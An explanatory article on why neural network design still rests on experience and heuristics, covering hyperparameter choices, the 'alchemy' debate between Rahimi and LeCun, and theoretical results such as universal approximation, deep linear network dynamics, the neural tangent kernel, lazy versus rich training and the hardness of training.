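# Why neural network design relies on experience and heuristics, and what this means for predicting behaviour

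## What the designer of a neural network has to choose

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer trains the network by running it on examples, measuring how wrong the outputs are, and changing the numbers slightly to make the outputs less wrong. Such networks recognise speech, label photographs, translate between languages and power today's chatbots.

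Before training starts, the designer has to decide how large the function is, how its parts connect and how big each change during training should be. No general theory yet lets a designer calculate all of these choices. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging, but they also write that people still train networks with methods discovered "largely through trial and error". Whether anyone can predict the behaviour of a network designed this way is a separate question.

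### A network that reads digits

The standard teaching example is recognising handwritten digits. The public MNIST dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each showing one digit on a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. The network's input is therefore a list of 784 numbers, x₁ to x₇₈₄, each from 0 (white) to 1 (black).

Next comes a layer of, say, 30 units. Each unit multiplies every pixel value by a weight of its own, adds up the products, and adds one more number, its bias:

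z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b

The unit then passes z through an activation function, a fixed curve such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. Without this curve, a second layer would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The 30 results feed a second layer of ten units, one for each digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose unit has the largest output. Engineers call the layer of 30 units "hidden" only because it lies between the input and the output.

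Even this small network has 23,860 weights and biases, 785 for each of the 30 hidden units and 31 for each of the ten outputs. They start as random values, so the untrained network's outputs are no better than guesses. To improve it, the designer needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a picture of a 6, the right output is 1 from the unit for 6 and 0 from the other nine. A simple loss squares the differences between the right and actual outputs and averages them over the images.

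Calculus supplies the gradient, which is a list of slopes: for every weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. An algorithm called backpropagation works out all 23,860 slopes together. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little way downhill:

new w = w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

The factor η is the learning rate. If the step is small enough, the loss falls by roughly η times the squared length of the gradient. If the step is too large, this straight-line estimate becomes inaccurate and the loss can rise. In practice, the computer estimates the gradient from a small random batch of images, takes a step, and draws the next batch. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

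Training finds the weights and biases, which together make up the network's parameters. The designer chose the architecture, meaning the kinds of layers, their number (the depth), the number of units in each (the width) and how they connect. The designer also chose the loss and the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Settings chosen by a person rather than learned from data are called hyperparameters. Simon and colleagues include among these the width, the depth, the learning rate, the batch size and the spread of the initial random weights. Using ten output units was another choice, since four would be enough in principle: four on-off signals can encode sixteen answers.

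Some of these choices determine whether the classifier works at all. With 30 hidden units, batches of ten images, a learning rate of 3 and 30 passes through the training images, the network classifies about 95 percent of the test images correctly. With a learning rate of 100, it stays near 10 percent, no better than guessing. Widening the hidden layer to 100 units raises accuracy from about 95 to about 96.6 percent, but with a learning rate of 0.001 the wider network reaches only 21 percent after 30 passes. A run stuck at 10 percent gives little hint of the cause, so someone new to the problem could just as easily suspect the starting weights, the amount of data or the architecture as the learning rate.

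### Transformers, pretraining and fine-tuning

Today's language models use the same ingredients on a far larger scale. Most are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. For each token, its attention layers compute how much weight to give to other tokens in the text, then blend in their numbers in those proportions. Earlier translation networks worked through a sentence one word at a time or through a sliding window, and Vaswani and colleagues dropped both methods. Their main evidence was that the new network beat the best earlier results on English-to-German translation by more than 2 points on BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, and took much less time to train.

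Developers first pretrain a language model, usually by having it predict the next token in a huge and varied collection of text. This stage uses most of the training data and produces a model that can continue almost any text but has not been trained specifically to answer questions or follow instructions.

Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller and narrower dataset. Developers now often run several such stages and call them post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes a phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised material, such as code and mathematics, with general text. The openly documented model *Olmo 3* (2025) went through pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts. Its developers then applied supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on comparisons between answers,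 and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Each stage has its own data and hyperparameters. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, gains in ability come increasingly from post-training.

### Rules, heuristics and recipes

Trying every combination of settings to find the best one would usually take too long. Ten settings with five candidate values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At an hour per training run, one machine would need about 1,115 years to test them all, and a thousand machines would need a little over a year. The search is even less practical for a large language model, because a single training run takes weeks on thousands of processors.

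Tuning one setting at a time would take only about 50 runs, but this works only if the best value of each setting stays the same when the others change. Often it doesn't. The best learning rate, for instance, depends on the batch size. So designers need some way to skip most of the combinations, and the methods they use vary widely in reliability.

A design rule gives a good setting from known facts about the task and the network, without trial runs on the system being built. Under the linear scaling rule, for example, if a learning rate of 0.1 works with batches of 256 examples, then batches of 512 need a rate of 0.2 and half as many steps, and training follows nearly the same course. Someone still has to find the first learning rate, but the rule has a mathematical basis. Simon and colleagues explain that this basis limits the rule to SGD, and that for optimizers that adapt the step to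 each weight, theorists have argued for scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size instead.

A heuristic is a guide that has worked before but has no proof or general guarantee. One example is the advice to give the digit classifier ten outputs, one for each digit, instead of four that encode the digit in binary. A plausible explanation is that hidden units might respond to loops and strokes, which have more to do with being a 6 than with the second binary digit of 6. That may be right, but the trained network doesn't have to work that way. The reason to use ten outputs is that they did better when people tried both.

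A team that copies the recipe of a system that worked, such as the layer layout, optimizer settings and order of stages from *Olmo 3*, avoids thousands of decisions. It also inherits choices that may have made no difference or suited only the original data, and it cannot tell which ones those are from the recipe alone.

### How many hidden units?

Heuristics can also be wrong and survive for years. In the 1990s, textbooks and software manuals offered formulas for the number of hidden units. Sarle (2002) collected five in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7*, a long-running guide for an internet discussion group. One set the size of the hidden layer somewhere between the sizes of the input and output layers. Another, from a software vendor, set it at two-thirds of the total number of inputs and outputs. Two books set a maximum of twice the number of inputs, and a conference paper used the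 number of dimensions needed to capture 70 to 90 percent of the variance in the inputs.

For the digit classifier, the first formula allows anything from 10 to 784 units, the second gives 529, and the upper limit is 1,568. Rules this loose are hard to refute on such a task. Sarle called the formulas "nonsense" because they ignore the number of training examples, the noise in them and the complexity of the function, and he gave small cases where they fail. The table compares his estimates of the units needed with the results of two of the formulas.

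| Task | Inputs, outputs | Two-thirds formula | Ceiling of twice the inputs | Units needed, per Sarle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each output is true when a certain subset of true-or-false inputs is all true | 100, 100 | 133 | 200 | 0 |
| Tell two interlocking spirals apart | 2, 1 | 2 | 4 | about 50 |
| Reproduce a sine wave for inputs from 0 to 100 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 to 25 |

The sine wave needs 20 to 25 units with an S-shaped activation function, but only one if the activation function is a sine. The right width therefore depends on the designer's choice of activation function, so a formula based only on inputs and outputs cannot determine it.

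The choice of how many hidden layers to use adds a further complication. Sarle trained networks to reproduce a surface with one hill and one valley. A network with a single hidden layer of 50 units had 201 weights and reached a test error of 0.008. A network with four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second did almost as well, with an error of 0.009 and only 25 weights. Adding a third unit to the second layer produced a network with a higher error, 0.021, even though it could represent everything the smaller network could, because training settled on a poor solution.

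Sarle's *Neural Network FAQ, part 4 of 7* (2002) traces the formulas for hidden layer size to a few introductory books. One author, Swingler, credited the limit of twice the number of inputs to work by Hecht-Nielsen, which built on a theorem of the mathematician Kolmogorov. Hecht-Nielsen had doubted that the result was directly useful, since nobody knew how to construct the activation functions it required. Swingler also cited a paper by Kurkova, but it dealt with two hidden layers, staircase-like activation functions and a potentially very large second layer. The limit was therefore applied to a different kind of network from the one the theorem described. Another formula, which sets the hidden layer's size between those of the input and output layers, appeared in a research manuscript that cited a programming book for it until a reviewer objected.

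A more credible rule allowed no more than one weight for every 30 training examples. It addresses a real danger, overfitting, in which a network matches accidents of its training data and does badly on new cases. Yet for 60,000 digit images it would permit only 2,000 weights, enough for two hidden units, while the network with 30 hidden units and 23,860 weights does well on new images. Sarle thought such ratios crude at best and noted experiments in which oversized networks had lower error on new cases. He advised training several networks of different sizes, estimating each one's error on new cases, and keeping the best. In most situations, he saw no other way to choose the size.

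Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) took a similar view of the other settings. In *Efficient Backprop*, they published some of the tricks that practitioners used and tried to explain why they worked, but they knew of "no foolproof recipe" for choices such as the number of layers and the learning rate (quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *8 Tricks for Configuring Backpropagation to Train Better Neural Networks*).

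### The "alchemy" dispute

By 2017 neural networks dominated the field, and Ali Rahimi of Google restated the old complaint more sharply, saying that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting a test-of-time award that he and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, had won at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that the comparison was partly a compliment, since alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and medicines. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and Rahimi did not want systems that govern healthcare or influence elections to rest on that kind of knowledge.

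Yann LeCun, first author of the 1998 paper on tricks and by then director of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years over their lack of guarantees, despite ample evidence that they worked. He compared choosing a weaker method because one can prove things about it to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing they fell somewhere else.

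The history supports LeCun's claim that building came before theory, but it does not show that builders can do without the theory once it arrives. Simon and colleagues use the same example to argue for the value of theory, since aerodynamics later made better aircraft possible. In the blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a theorist accepts LeCun's point where the goal is practical, but argues that someone who wants to understand the subject does well to start with the cases that are easiest to analyse.

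Within hours, Rahimi conceded many of the disputed points in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He wrote that alchemical approaches are important and that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems" that could teach newcomers what experts like LeCun know from long practice. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which he wrote with Recht, explains that by rigor they chiefly meant better experiments, and that they were not asking anyone to invent more slowly. It also describes how the field's habits make design choices depend on each other. Practitioners adjust an architecture until the usual optimizers can train it, so a faster optimizer may then do worse on unseen data because nobody selected the architecture to suit it. *Google AI Expert* reports that Rahimi and several colleagues proposed a remedy at a conference the following year. They suggested ablation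 tests, in which researchers delete the parts of a new algorithm one at a time and see whether it still works.

Rahimi and LeCun agreed that understanding is good and that people should be able to use methods they cannot yet explain. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post written that same week, complains with some justification that LeCun had rebutted claims Rahimi never made. The two men disagreed about how the field should judge itself until it can explain its methods. Rahimi and Recht thought "because it worked" was a justification of last resort, and that researchers were relying on it too readily. LeCun saw this as a normal stage in a technology's growth, and thought that scolding people for it could drive them away from methods that work.

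Rahimi and LeCun also disagreed about whether simple, general facts about neural networks exist. Rahimi's request assumes that at least some do. LeCun accepted the point about teaching but replied, in the exchange that Synced records, that simple theorems specific to neural networks might not exist. Physicists have no general formula for three bodies moving under each other's gravity, or for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and networks might be like that. The comparison with fluids does not clearly favour LeCun, however. Nobody can write down the path of a turbulent fluid, but, as Simon and colleagues point out, an engineer can predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent from one number, calculated from the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity.

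## What has been proved about simple networks

The best-known simple theorem about neural networks dates from 1989 and concerns what a network with one hidden layer can represent. Later results describe the whole course of training, but only for networks that theorists simplified to make the equations solvable, either by removing the activation functions or by making the layers extremely wide.

### Universal approximation

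Take a network like the digit classifier, but with a single output that just adds up the results of the hidden units. With N hidden units, it computes

G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is the list of inputs, w₁·x + b₁ is the first hidden unit's weighted sum plus its bias, σ is the activation function, and a₁ is the weight on that unit's result. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the following. Let σ be any continuous function that approaches 1 for large positive inputs and 0 for large negative ones, as the sigmoid does. Let f be any continuous function of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and pick any tolerance ε greater than 0. Then there is some number of units N, with some choice of weights and biases, for which

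|G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in that range.

With one input it is easy to see why. When w is very large, the unit σ(w(x − c)) is almost 0 to the left of c and almost 1 to the right, so it is nearly a step. Subtracting a step at d from a step at c leaves a bump between c and d, and enough narrow bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve. A rising curve needs only steps. For example, ten steps, each 0.1 high and placed where x² equals 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, approximate f(x) = x² between 0 and 1 to within about 0.05. Twenty steps would halve the error.

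With many inputs, a steep unit's output changes abruptly across a flat boundary, and bumps are harder to build from such units. Cybenko instead argued by contradiction, without constructing a network. He supposed that networks could not approximate some continuous function to arbitrary accuracy, however many units they had. Standard theorems of analysis would then give a way to spread positive and negative mass over the input space, not zero everywhere, so that the output of every possible hidden unit, weighted by this mass, totals zero. Because steep units are nearly steps, the mass on each side of every flat boundary would also have to total zero. Only a spread that is zero everywhere has that property, which contradicts the assumption.

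Kolmogorov's theorem, which lay behind one of the old formulas for the number of hidden units, gives an exact representation but needs several different activation functions. Cybenko's theorem gives only an approximation but uses the same ordinary activation function throughout. Hornik (1991), who had proved a version of the theorem with two colleagues at about the same time as Cybenko, extended it to any activation function that is continuous, bounded and not constant. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) extended it further to almost any function that is not a polynomial, including the now common rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Polynomials don't work because adding any number of quadratics, for example, only gives another quadratic.

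Cybenko also applied the theorem to classification, where the right answer jumps at the border between classes and so isn't continuous. For any division of the input space into finitely many regions, some network gives nearly the right answer everywhere except on a set of points whose total volume is as small as one likes. The theorem does not control where those points lie, so they could include recognisable handwritten digits, which fill only a minute part of the space of all 784-pixel images. But if there is a gap between the classes, a network can classify every point outside the gap correctly.

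These results prove only that a suitable network exists. Dividing each pixel's range into just two halves splits the space of digit images into 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, cells, so no one could build a network with a separate bump for each cell. Many functions need far fewer units than that, but Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms". The theorem also doesn't cover training, and gradient descent may not find good weights even if they exist.

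### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers but no activation functions, so its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Its training is still complicated because the weights in different layers multiply each other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such a network learns.

The smallest case has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with a weight a going into the hidden unit and a weight b coming out. For an input of 1, the output is the product u = ab. If the right output is s, the loss is ½(s − u)². Its slope is −b(s − u) with respect to a and −a(s − u) with respect to b. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope, so when the steps are very small,

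da/dt = b(s − u) and db/dt = a(s − u)

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The product rule then gives

du/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − u)

Both a² and b² grow at the rate 2ab(s − u), so the difference between them never changes. Weights that start equal therefore stay equal, which is a reasonable assumption when both start close to zero. In that case a² = b² = u, and the equation becomes

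du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit. Starting from u₀, its solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

The product starts at u₀ and reaches half its target s at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). For u₀ = 0.01, this time is ln(299)/6 ≈ 0.95 when s = 3 and ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.30 when s = 1.

| Time t | Progress towards s = 3 | Progress towards s = 1 |
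|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 17% |
| 2.30 | nearly 100% | 50% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 97% |

At first the weights barely change, because the slope for each contains the other as a factor and both are small. Then they grow quickly together. The larger target is reached sooner because the network has two layers. With a single weight u, the equation would be du/dt = s − u, and u would get halfway to either target at about t = 0.7.

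A larger linear network learns many such products at once. The singular value decomposition splits the table of correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data into separate patterns. Each pattern pairs a combination of inputs with a combination of outputs and has a strength s. Saxe and colleagues showed that if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights line up with the patterns, each pattern grows independently according to the equation above. The time to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns the strongest patterns first.

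Saxe and colleagues checked this on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree so that items on nearby branches shared more features. The broadest divisions in such a tree are the strongest patterns. For example, the difference between plants and animals affects many more features than the difference between two songbirds, so a network would learn it earlier. Previous work had used the same kind of network to model how infants form broad categories before narrow ones. Networks that started from small random weights, without the special alignment, followed the predicted curves closely. Networks with an S-shaped activation function did too, although the researchers warned that this agreement probably depended on the problem.

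In this setting, the question of how many hidden units to use has an exact answer, because a linear network with ten hidden units learns the ten strongest patterns in the data and drops the rest. It also has no poor local minima, because wherever the loss is flat but above its minimum, moving in some direction still lowers it. This second result doesn't carry over to ordinary networks, since Sarle's three-layer network settled on a poor solution after gaining a unit.

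A linear network cannot separate two interlocking spirals or do anything else that needs a curved boundary. The order of learning seems to extend beyond linear networks. According to Simon and colleagues, ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. In linear networks, smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier batches all strengthen the tendency to learn one part of the task before another. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the theory, reports that deep linear networks also describe some kinds of training without labels.

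### Very wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

The other main simplification keeps the activation functions and makes the hidden layers very wide. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that a straight-line estimate then describes the effect of training on the output almost perfectly:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g₁(x)Δ₁ + g₂(x)Δ₂ + …

Here f₀(x) is the output of the untrained network for input x, Δ₁ is the total change in the first weight since training began, and g₁(x) is the slope of the output with respect to that weight, measured before training. The formula has one such term for every weight and bias. It is linear in the weights, so training it is a form of linear regression. It can still describe curved functions of the input, because the slopes g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on are curved functions of x.

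A rough calculation shows why width helps. Suppose a network adds up the results of m hidden units and divides by √m, which keeps the starting output at a moderate size. To change the output by about 1, each unit only has to change by about 1/√m in a useful direction, since m contributions of (1/√m) × (1/√m) add up to 1. The error in the straight-line estimate depends on the square of each change, so it is about m × (1/√m) × (1/m) = 1/√m. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01, the output changes by about 1, and the estimate is off by about 0.01. Lee and colleagues proved that the error shrinks at this rate for fully connected networks of any depth, provided they are trained on squared error with a learning rate below a certain threshold.

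Theorists describe training in such a network with the neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs:

Θ(x, x′) = g₁(x)g₁(x′) + g₂(x)g₂(x′) + …

The kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much training on one input, x′, changes the output for another, x. If the output for a training image x′ is too low by e, one gradient step with learning rate η changes the output for any image x by about η × e × Θ(x, x′). The kernel value is usually large for two similar images of a seven, so correcting the output for one also changes the output for the other.

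In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes as training adjusts them. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that both effects disappear as the width goes to infinity. The kernel is a sum over so many random units that the randomness averages out, and each unit changes so little that the kernel stays constant during training. The kernel then depends only on the depth, the activation function and the spread of the starting weights, so a theorist can calculate it without building the network.

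The predictions of the fully trained network then follow from a formula:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

X is the set of training inputs and y their correct outputs. Θ(X, X) is the table of kernel values for every pair of training inputs, and the superscript −1 denotes the matrix inverse. With a single training image x₁, a target of 1 and a starting output of zero, the formula for a new image x reduces to Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁). If the new image's kernel value with the training image is 80 percent of the training image's kernel value with itself, the output is 0.8. With more examples, the inverse corrects for the overlap between them. Apart from the starting output, this is kernel regression, a standard statistical method.

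Lee and colleagues tested the idea by training 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, each from a different random start. The average output and the spread around it followed the calculated curves throughout training. They also compared a wide image-recognition network with its straight-line version, training both on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The two stayed close in outputs, loss and accuracy. The match improved with width and got worse with more data, so a larger dataset needs a wider network to match as closely.

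### Calculating the average error on new cases

A fixed kernel also lets researchers estimate how well the trained network will do on new inputs. The kernel and the distribution of inputs determine a list of patterns, each with its own strength λ, and any function the network might have to learn is a mixture of them. Over training time t, the error along each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). Jacot and colleagues calculated the three largest strengths for 512 handwritten digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The strongest pattern is nearly the same for every image, and the error along it shrinks about 42 times as fast as the error along the next one.

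With limited data, the network learns some patterns well and others hardly at all. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, gave each pattern a "learnability" between 0 and 1, which measures how much of it kernel regression recovers on average from n examples:

L = λ/(λ + κ)

The number κ is the same for every pattern and takes whatever value makes all the learnabilities add up to n. This assumes that the regression fits its training data exactly, with no penalty on complicated solutions. If the examples contain no noise, the expected squared error on new cases is

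n/(n − ΣL²) × Σ(1 − L)²v²

where v is the amount of each pattern in the target and the sums run over all patterns.

Suppose there are 400 examples and 1,000 patterns, and the target is scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. If every pattern is equally strong, each has a learnability of 0.4 and the formula gives an error of 0.6. Now suppose 400 of the patterns are about 126 times as strong as the other 600. The learnability of the strong patterns rises to 0.9, which leaves 40 of the total of 400 for the weak patterns, or one-fifteenth each. The error falls to about 0.05 on a target made of strong patterns but rises to about 4.75 on one made of weak patterns, far worse than always answering zero, because the regression fits the data with the wrong patterns. No kernel can do well on every task, and since the architecture determines the kernel, it also determines which tasks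 a network of this kind will do well.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that the learnabilities add up to n for kernel regression, but they derived the error formula using an approximation that they justified by experiment. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, had already derived an equivalent formula using a method from statistical physics that isn't rigorous either. Using the kernel of a two-layer network, they predicted how the error would fall with more examples when telling handwritten 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The predictions still closely matched the measured errors, including the faster improvement on 0s and 1s. The patterns had similar strengths in both tasks, but the strong ones contained more of the difference between 0 and 1 than between 8 and 9. They also found that adding examples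 can temporarily increase the error when the data are noisy.

### Lazy and rich training

In an infinitely wide network of this kind, the slopes g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on come from the random starting weights, and training only changes how they are combined. The network doesn't learn features, meaning that training doesn't change how it represents its inputs internally. Theorists disagree about the full definition of feature learning, but they all accept the minimum that Simon and colleagues give in their 2026 survey, which is that the hidden units' outputs for a given input must change from their starting values. In the infinitely wide network, those outputs stay at their starting values throughout training.

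Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that a model's weights can barely move during training because of the scale of its output, and that widening a network is only one way to produce this effect. They multiplied the output by a factor α and set it to zero at the start of training. They proved that, over any fixed training time, the weights move by at most an amount proportional to 1/α, and the model's output approaches that of its linear approximation around the starting weights as α grows. This holds for almost any smooth model, not only neural networks.

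In the two-weight network, for example, if both weights start at 1, the output is α(ab − 1) and the target is 1, then the product ab has to reach 1 + 1/α. With α = 0.1 it has to reach 11, so each weight grows from 1 to about 3.3 and the slopes more than triple. With α = 30 it only has to reach 1.033, so each weight grows by less than 2 percent and the slopes hardly change. Chizat and colleagues called the behaviour at α = 30 lazy training, and theorists now call the behaviour at α = 0.1 rich.

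To show both in one network, they used a "teacher" network with three hidden ReLU units to label 15 points on a circle, and trained a "student" network with 20 hidden units to reproduce the labels. They changed the size of the student's starting weights rather than α. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases this has the same effect, since doubling every weight multiplies the output by four. The student's units moved a long way and gathered along the teacher's three directions when the starting weights were small, but barely moved when the starting weights were large. Both students fitted the 15 points almost perfectly, so the training loss could not be used to tell them apart.

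The difference did show on new data. In a larger version of the experiment, with 100 inputs, 1,000 examples and 50 student units, the error on new cases rose as the starting weights grew, then levelled off at exactly the straight-line version's error. Simon and colleagues repeated the small experiment with 200 student units, changing the output multiplier directly. With the multiplier at 0.1, the units clustered around the teacher's directions, and at 30 they barely moved.

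Chizat and colleagues then tried two widely used image-recognition architectures on CIFAR-10. Widened versions of the two networks classified 89.7 and 91.0 percent of the test images correctly when trained normally, but only 61.7 and 56.7 percent when trained lazily. The lazy results are well below the 84.2 percent reached by an older method that combines fixed random features. Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of training the lazy versions, which classified only 61.0 and 55.0 percent of their training images correctly. Another group reached 77.4 percent with a lazy network of a specially designed architecture, which is still clearly worse than normal training.

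These results are compatible with the close match that Lee and colleagues found. A designer can make a network wide enough, and train it gently enough, for the straight-line version to predict its behaviour. Chizat and colleagues accepted this, but argued that networks that perform well in practice are far from the straight-line regime. Lee and colleagues had suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might be close to it, though they allowed that some layers of modern networks might not be. For networks trained from scratch on images, the accuracy figures support Chizat and colleagues' view. Fine-tuning may be different, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the straight-line regime while being fine-tuned.

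An infinitely wide network can learn features if the sum over its m hidden units is divided by m instead of √m as m grows. Each unit then has to change by about 1, not 1/√m, to change the output by 1, so the features have to change however wide the network is. When Chizat and colleagues added units to their student network, the error on new cases grew under the √m scaling and stayed close to zero under the m scaling. Other theorists extended the m scaling to deep networks, and it became the basis of a practical rule for choosing learning rates, the maximal update parametrization.

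Depth raises a similar choice in residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to a running total. Dividing each correction by the number of layers makes the total change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing by its square root makes the total behave more like a random walk. Transformers built in these two ways reach different solutions, and Simon and colleagues write that it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

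Rich training is much harder to calculate than lazy training. In the two-layer case, theorists can replace the units with a distribution and write an equation for how that distribution changes, but in general they have no closed formula for the final predictions, as they do for lazy training. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives exact solutions that cover both regimes, but only for deep linear networks. For some nonlinear problems, such as a target that depends on only a few directions among many random inputs, theorists have proved that a network that learns features needs fewer examples than any kernel method. Each of these results relies on its own assumptions about the data. Simon and colleagues' first open problem for the field is to find a general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its inputs and its weights.

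## Why those proofs do not select a design

These theorems are not enough to calculate how many layers the digit classifier should have or which learning rate to use. Universal approximation does not give the network's size, and the exact solutions apply only to simplified networks. Other theorems and experiments help explain why these choices are hard to derive from theory.

### What extra layers can do

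Cybenko's theorem needs only one hidden layer, so it gives no reason to use more. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved that extra layers can sometimes save an enormous number of units. The idea starts from a function shaped like a tent:

T(x) = 2x for x from 0 to ½, and 2 − 2x for x from ½ to 1

Two ReLU units can compute T(x). Feeding the result through a second copy gives T(T(x)), which has two peaks, because the first copy runs through the whole range from 0 to 1 twice. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks, so ten layers of two units produce a sawtooth with 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces. In a network with a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend to the output, so producing the same curve takes at least 1,023 units instead of 20.

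Telgarsky's theorem extends this to approximation. For every whole number k, there is a function that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, while every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units is wrong by at least 1/64 on average. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a network with at most 20 layers would need more than a million to get below that error. For k = 10, the theorem doesn't show that the deep network is smaller, because it has 3,012 units and the theorem only rules out shallow networks with up to 1,024. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) proved an exponential gap in size between networks of two and three layers, using functions of many inputs that are far less steep than a sawtooth.

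Telgarsky's theorem gives only one sawtooth function for each k, and few practical tasks resemble a sawtooth with hundreds of teeth. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) showed that standard training algorithms cannot learn a version of Telgarsky's function, even in networks deep enough to represent it.

Theorists would like to prove similar results for "benign" functions, which are not too steep and which a computer can calculate quickly. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) explains why they may not be able to. A proof that there is a benign function which reasonably sized networks of some fixed depth, six or more, cannot approximate would also settle a question about logic circuits that probably cannot be settled with familiar proof methods. This line of theory therefore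 does not help a designer choose between 12 layers and 24.

### The difficulty of training three units

Once the architecture is fixed, someone still has to find the weights. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs one of two values depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, as is a version of the travelling salesman problem. Nobody knows a method for any NP-complete problem that stays fast as the problem grows, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

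The proof encodes a known NP-complete puzzle as training data. The puzzle is to divide items into two groups so that none of the listed teams falls entirely into one group. With items 1, 2 and 3 and the teams {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the solution is to put item 2 in one group and items 1 and 3 in the other. The training set for this puzzle has three on-off inputs. The network must output "no" for 100, 010 and 001, which stand for the single items, and "yes" for 000, 110 and 011, which stand for the empty set and the two teams. If one hidden unit accepts 000 but rejects both 100 and 010, its weighted sum forces it to reject 110 too, which would be wrong. The two hidden units therefore have to divide the items between them as the puzzle requires. Six extra examples rule out other ways of fitting the data.

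The theorem shows that, in the worst case, a set of examples is hard to fit (unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution), but photographs and text may not be such sets. It also concerns threshold units, which have a slope of zero almost everywhere, so nobody could train them by gradient descent. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) placed the training problem in a class that researchers believe is harder than the NP-complete problems, but acknowledged that people in practice may not need the exact optimum. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) contrasted the same pessimistic theorems with people's success in training networks on many problems.

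Blum and Rivest's results show how much the difficulty of training depends on the design. They found a variant of their network that is also NP-complete to train. But a single unit that receives the original inputs and the products of all pairs of them can fit any examples that the variant can fit, and linear programming, a standard method, finds its weights quickly. Blum and Rivest concluded that finding a suitable network and input encoding is important, but they had no general way to do it. Searching for the smallest network doesn't avoid the difficulty. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the minimum number of hidden units is NP-hard, even with a single input, and presents this as a justification for heuristic methods. This is also a worst-case result, so a good rule could still exist for the networks people build.

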